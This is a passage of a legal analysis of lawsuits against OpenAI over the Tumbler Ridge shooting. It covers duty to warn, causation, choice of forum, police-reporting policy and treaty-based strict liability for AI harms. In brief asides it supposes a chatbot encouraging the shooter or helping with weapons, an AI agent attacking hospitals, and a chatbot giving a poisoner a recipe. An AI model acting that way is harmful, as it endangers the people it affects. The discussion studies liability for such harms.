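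OpenAI denies that it has any such "special duty", and has a good precedent for its position. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn because he had not threatened a particular child. Unless Van Rootselaar named her school or a person in June 2025, OpenAI can argue that it had nobody to warn.

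One answer is that a therapist's duty rests partly on her training in judging who is dangerous, and OpenAI employed people to make the same judgement. OpenAI could also have told the police without knowing the victim's name, whereas the county in *Thompson* had less reason to tell them because it already had the offender in custody. *Smith v. Jones* (1999) also helps somewhat, because Canada's Supreme Court allowed even a lawyer's confidential information to be disclosed where an identifiable *group* faced a clear, serious and imminent danger. But the ruling permits disclosure without requiring it, and eight months is a long time for a danger to remain imminent.

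The plaintiffs may do better by arguing that ChatGPT made the attack more likely. A company that creates a risk must take reasonable care over it, even without a special relationship. In 1975 California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles after a disc jockey. One of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. If ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar or helped her with weapons, which the transcripts may show, the radio station is a closer comparison than the therapist. OpenAI answers that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 percent after she complained about its newer versions in the autumn of 2025, which would weaken the link to a shooting in February.

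The failure to warn also raises a problem of causation. The province's lawyers write that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", but they will have to show that it probably would have. That depends on what the police could lawfully have done in the summer of 2025 about a teenager who had described violence to a chatbot. In its motions, OpenAI mentions local policing, mental-health treatment and firearms regulation, so it will presumably argue that Canadian institutions had their own chances to prevent the shooting.

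These rules don't depend on the victim's nationality. OpenAI also denies that it had a duty to warn in the case of a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The question of duty is therefore the same for a student in Tumbler Ridge as for one in Tallahassee. OpenAI also didn't lack information because of the distance, since its employees knew which country's police to call. The border matters because it lets the company dispute which law applies and which court should hear the case.

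### Which country's law, and which country's court

A court in San Francisco might keep the cases but still apply British Columbian law, in which case the parents of the dead children would have gained very little by suing in California.

When two places' laws differ and both places have a real interest in the outcome, a Californian court applies the law of the place whose interests would suffer more if the court ignored its law. The families' best precedent is *Hurtado* (1974), which concerned a Mexican man killed in a car crash in California. Mexico limited what his widow and children could recover, but California's Supreme Court held that Mexico had no interest in using that limit to protect Californian defendants from Mexican claimants. British Columbia is itself suing OpenAI, so it has even less interest in shielding the company. But the crash in *Hurtado* happened in California, and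 in 2010 the same court gave heavy weight to the place of injury when it applied Oklahoma's law to the claim of a man who had inhaled asbestos there. OpenAI would argue that the shooting is closer to the asbestos case because the injuries happened outside California.

OpenAI argues that the lawsuits belong in Canada under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge dismiss a case she has power to hear because a court elsewhere is much better placed to hear it. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company says that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials who would testify live in British Columbia, where a Californian court cannot summon them. It also argues that the province's interest in the tragedy "far outweighs California's generalized interest" in regulating companies based in the state.

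The US Supreme Court's decision in *Piper Aircraft* (1981) helps OpenAI. After an American-made plane crashed in Scotland, the Court upheld the dismissal of the Scottish families' suit. It held that a foreigner's choice of an American court deserves less respect than an American's, and that less generous law abroad is usually no reason to keep a case. A US court also dismissed the Bhopal victims' suit in 1986, and India settled with Union Carbide three years later for $470 million, after asking for more than $3 billion. In 2011, however, the Ninth Circuit revived a suit by Indigenous Peruvians against Occidental Petroleum, partly because they had sued the company in its home city. A defendant can hardly find it inconvenient to be in court near its own offices and witnesses. If the main question is why OpenAI kept quiet, the important witnesses are in San Francisco.

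In Ontario, OpenAI had argued the reverse, that a case brought by Canadians belonged in the United States. Canadian news publishers, including The Globe and Mail and CBC/Radio-Canada, had sued it there for training ChatGPT on their articles. In 2025 the Ontario Superior Court rejected OpenAI's argument. Canadian courts can hear a claim against a foreign company if the dispute has a real connection with the province, for example because the company does business or committed the wrong there. According to Mondaq, the judge found such connections for at least some of the OpenAI companies, which had allegedly scraped Canadian websites, and had made contracts and sold services in Ontario. OpenAI also failed to show that an American court was clearly more appropriate. The province's appeal court dismissed OpenAI's appeal in November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers'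 copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

In both cases, OpenAI has preferred the other country's courts to the ones its opponents chose. This is not necessarily hypocritical, because the cases differ. The publishers object to something that OpenAI says it did in the United States, while the shooting happened in Canada.

The Ontario ruling is good news for most people abroad, since they may not have to go to California to sue a developer. It is awkward for the Tumbler Ridge families because an American judge may dismiss a case in favor of a foreign court only if that court is a real alternative, and the ruling that OpenAI must answer in Canada makes that easier to show. British Columbia's legislature could reduce what the families would lose from a dismissal by letting parents recover adequate damages for the death of a child. It is odd for the province to pursue OpenAI in San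 Francisco while its own statute gives families so much reason to sue there.

### The case against calling the police

Canada has no rule about when an AI company must report a user, as CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, has pointed out. Its ministers have relied on pressure instead. Osman (2026) reported in March that the AI minister had asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year for any that should have gone to the RCMP. In June the government introduced a bill that would hold chatbot providers liable for harms (McLauchlan, 2026, *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide*).

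In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, warns against going much further. He argues that people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and that a company that fears liability will watch them more closely and report them more readily. He adds that the same rule would presumably extend to email and documents in cloud storage. He would make companies publish their standards for contacting the police and how often they contact them, and let government set uniform standards if the companies' own prove too strict.

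Even a reporting system that rarely makes mistakes could report far more innocent people than dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million Canadians use a chatbot and ten of them are planning a massacre. A system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly reports only one in 10,000 of the other users would report about 1,000 innocent people to the police. Some of them would be novelists, and others would be disturbed teenagers who needed a doctor but were visited by an armed officer.

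This objection is strong against automatic reporting but weaker against a duty that begins only when trained reviewers have read the conversations and concluded that a user is likely to kill someone. OpenAI already monitors accounts and has such reviewers, so that duty would require no new surveillance. But it would give companies a reason to hire fewer reviewers or tell them not to write down their conclusions, so a legislature that adopted it would also have to require a minimum of review. Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, made a related complaint to Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it".

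The objection is stronger when the police are foreign. The RCMP answers to independent courts, but a duty to report dangerous users to any country's police would send the private thoughts of dissidents to governments that call dissent terrorism. A developer could limit reports to threats of killing and disclose only what the police need to prevent it. It could also warn the intended victims directly, which can satisfy the duty in *Tarasoff*. In the most repressive countries neither safeguard would be enough, and the developer should sometimes stay silent.

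OpenAI's response has been only partial. In its letter to Ottawa, it promised Canadian police a direct contact because Canadian ministers had asked for one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, says that it notifies law enforcement of an "imminent and credible risk" to others, without limiting this to particular countries. But the policy doesn't ensure that OpenAI has a police contact in each country. For example, it is unclear whom OpenAI would call if someone in Lagos planned a similar attack.

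### When the harm is too large for a lawsuit

One judge can manage thirty-seven suits and a province's claim. But if an AI agent shut down hospitals in forty countries and 20,000 patients died, each family would have to find the right court, prove negligence and show which model was responsible. The first few hundred judgments might bankrupt the developer, leaving nothing for the other families.

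Governments have faced this problem with nuclear power, oil tankers and satellites. In each case they replaced negligence with strict liability, so victims must prove that the activity caused their loss but not that anyone was careless. The treaties otherwise differ considerably. The nuclear treaties date from the 1960s, though states have since revised them, the space treaty from 1972, and the main oil treaties from 1992.

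| | Nuclear accidents | Oil spills from tankers | Falling satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The plant's operator alone, whoever supplied the faulty part | The shipowner, then a fund | The state that launched it |
| Limit | States may cap it; under the revised Vienna Convention about $400 million must be available | About $120 million for the largest ships; up to about $1 billion with the funds | None |
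| Who stands behind the payer | Compulsory insurance, then the state | Compulsory insurance; levies on companies that import oil by sea | Nobody, since a state is paying |
| Where victims claim | Usually courts of the country where the accident happened | Courts of the country where the damage happened | Their government claims from the other government |
| If somebody causes the harm on purpose | Operator still pays, except in war or insurrection | Owner may escape, but the fund pays, except in war | State may escape if the claimant country's own people did it |
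| United States and China | United States has joined one treaty; China none | United States outside; China outside the fund except for Hong Kong | Both have joined |

Making one party pay for everything is called channelling. Under this rule, a farmer doesn't have to work out whether the reactor's designer or the pump's manufacturer was at fault, and insurers know whose risk they are covering. In return, industry asked for a limit on what that party pays, which leaves victims of a very large accident without full compensation. After the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, Spanish courts put the damage at about €1.5 billion, while the international fund's limit was about €172 million. The treaties also don't help victims of an accident in a country that hasn't joined them. The Soviet Union had joined no nuclear liability treaty before Chernobyl, and it paid foreign farmers nothing.

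The satellite treaty has had one real test, which also involved harm to Canada. On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a small nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Nobody was hurt. Canadian and American teams spent months searching, which cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million of this, chiefly under the 1972 treaty, one day before the treaty's one-year deadline. It did not have to show that Soviet engineers had made a mistake. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

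Canada recovered half of what it claimed and about a fifth of what it spent, after more than three years. That is a poor return, but Canada was seeking payment from a superpower during the Cold War, and no court could order it. If the two governments had not agreed, either could have asked for a commission to hear the claim, but the commission's award would have been only a recommendation unless both had agreed to be bound by it.

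If a similar treaty covered AI and an American agent damaged Canada's water systems, Canada could claim compensation from the United States without anyone having to decide whether the no-harm rule covers software or whether the developer had supervised the agent properly. Canada would still need to prove which model caused the damage. Satellites are much easier to trace than software because few countries launch them and others track them, while an agent may leave nothing that distinguishes it from competing agents.

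Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* sketches a global compensation system for AI that borrows strict liability, channelling, risk pooling and the sharing of losses among states from such schemes. It does not choose an institution to run the system. The International Law Commission's non-binding 2006 principles on the allocation of loss already include strict liability.

Channelling is the hardest part to adapt. A reactor has one operator, but a harmful chatbot may involve a developer, a local firm that modified the model and a user who lied to it. Making the developer solely liable would be simple for victims, and the developer is usually best able to buy insurance. But it would also make anyone who publishes a downloadable model liable for every later modification, which might end such publishing. That would hurt people in poor countries, who rely on free models more than most.

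Deliberate misuse causes a further difficulty, because the treaties would treat a case like Tumbler Ridge differently. Under the nuclear rule, OpenAI would pay even though a person chose to kill. The oil rule might excuse OpenAI and leave a fund to compensate the victims. Under the satellite rule, the United States could point out that the killer was a resident of the country making the claim. None of these seems right for a shooting with an ordinary gun, where the chatbot may have played a small part or none. Strict liability makes more sense where the model itself supplies the danger, as when an agent attacks a hospital on its own or a chatbot gives a poisoner a recipe he could not have found elsewhere. For a failure to call the police, negligence is still the better test, because the complaint is about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided.

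Pooling looks more practical. The oil funds collect from companies that import more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea, whether or not their own cargo spills, and an AI fund could collect from developers the same way. If developers' yearly sales were $100 billion, a levy of half a percent would raise $500 million a year. That would have covered the damage from the *Prestige* spill in about three or four years, but it would cover very little of the damage from a pandemic. The fund would also partly address Tran's worry about taxpayers underwriting private companies, since the industry would pay first.

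The United States already combines these ideas in its rules for private rocket launches. American launch companies must buy insurance against third-party claims, up to $500 million, and the government has promised to cover a further amount above that if Congress approves the money. It accepted this arrangement partly because the 1972 treaty makes the United States liable for harm that private launches cause to foreign victims. No treaty does the same for private AI models, so the government has had no similar liability to insure against.
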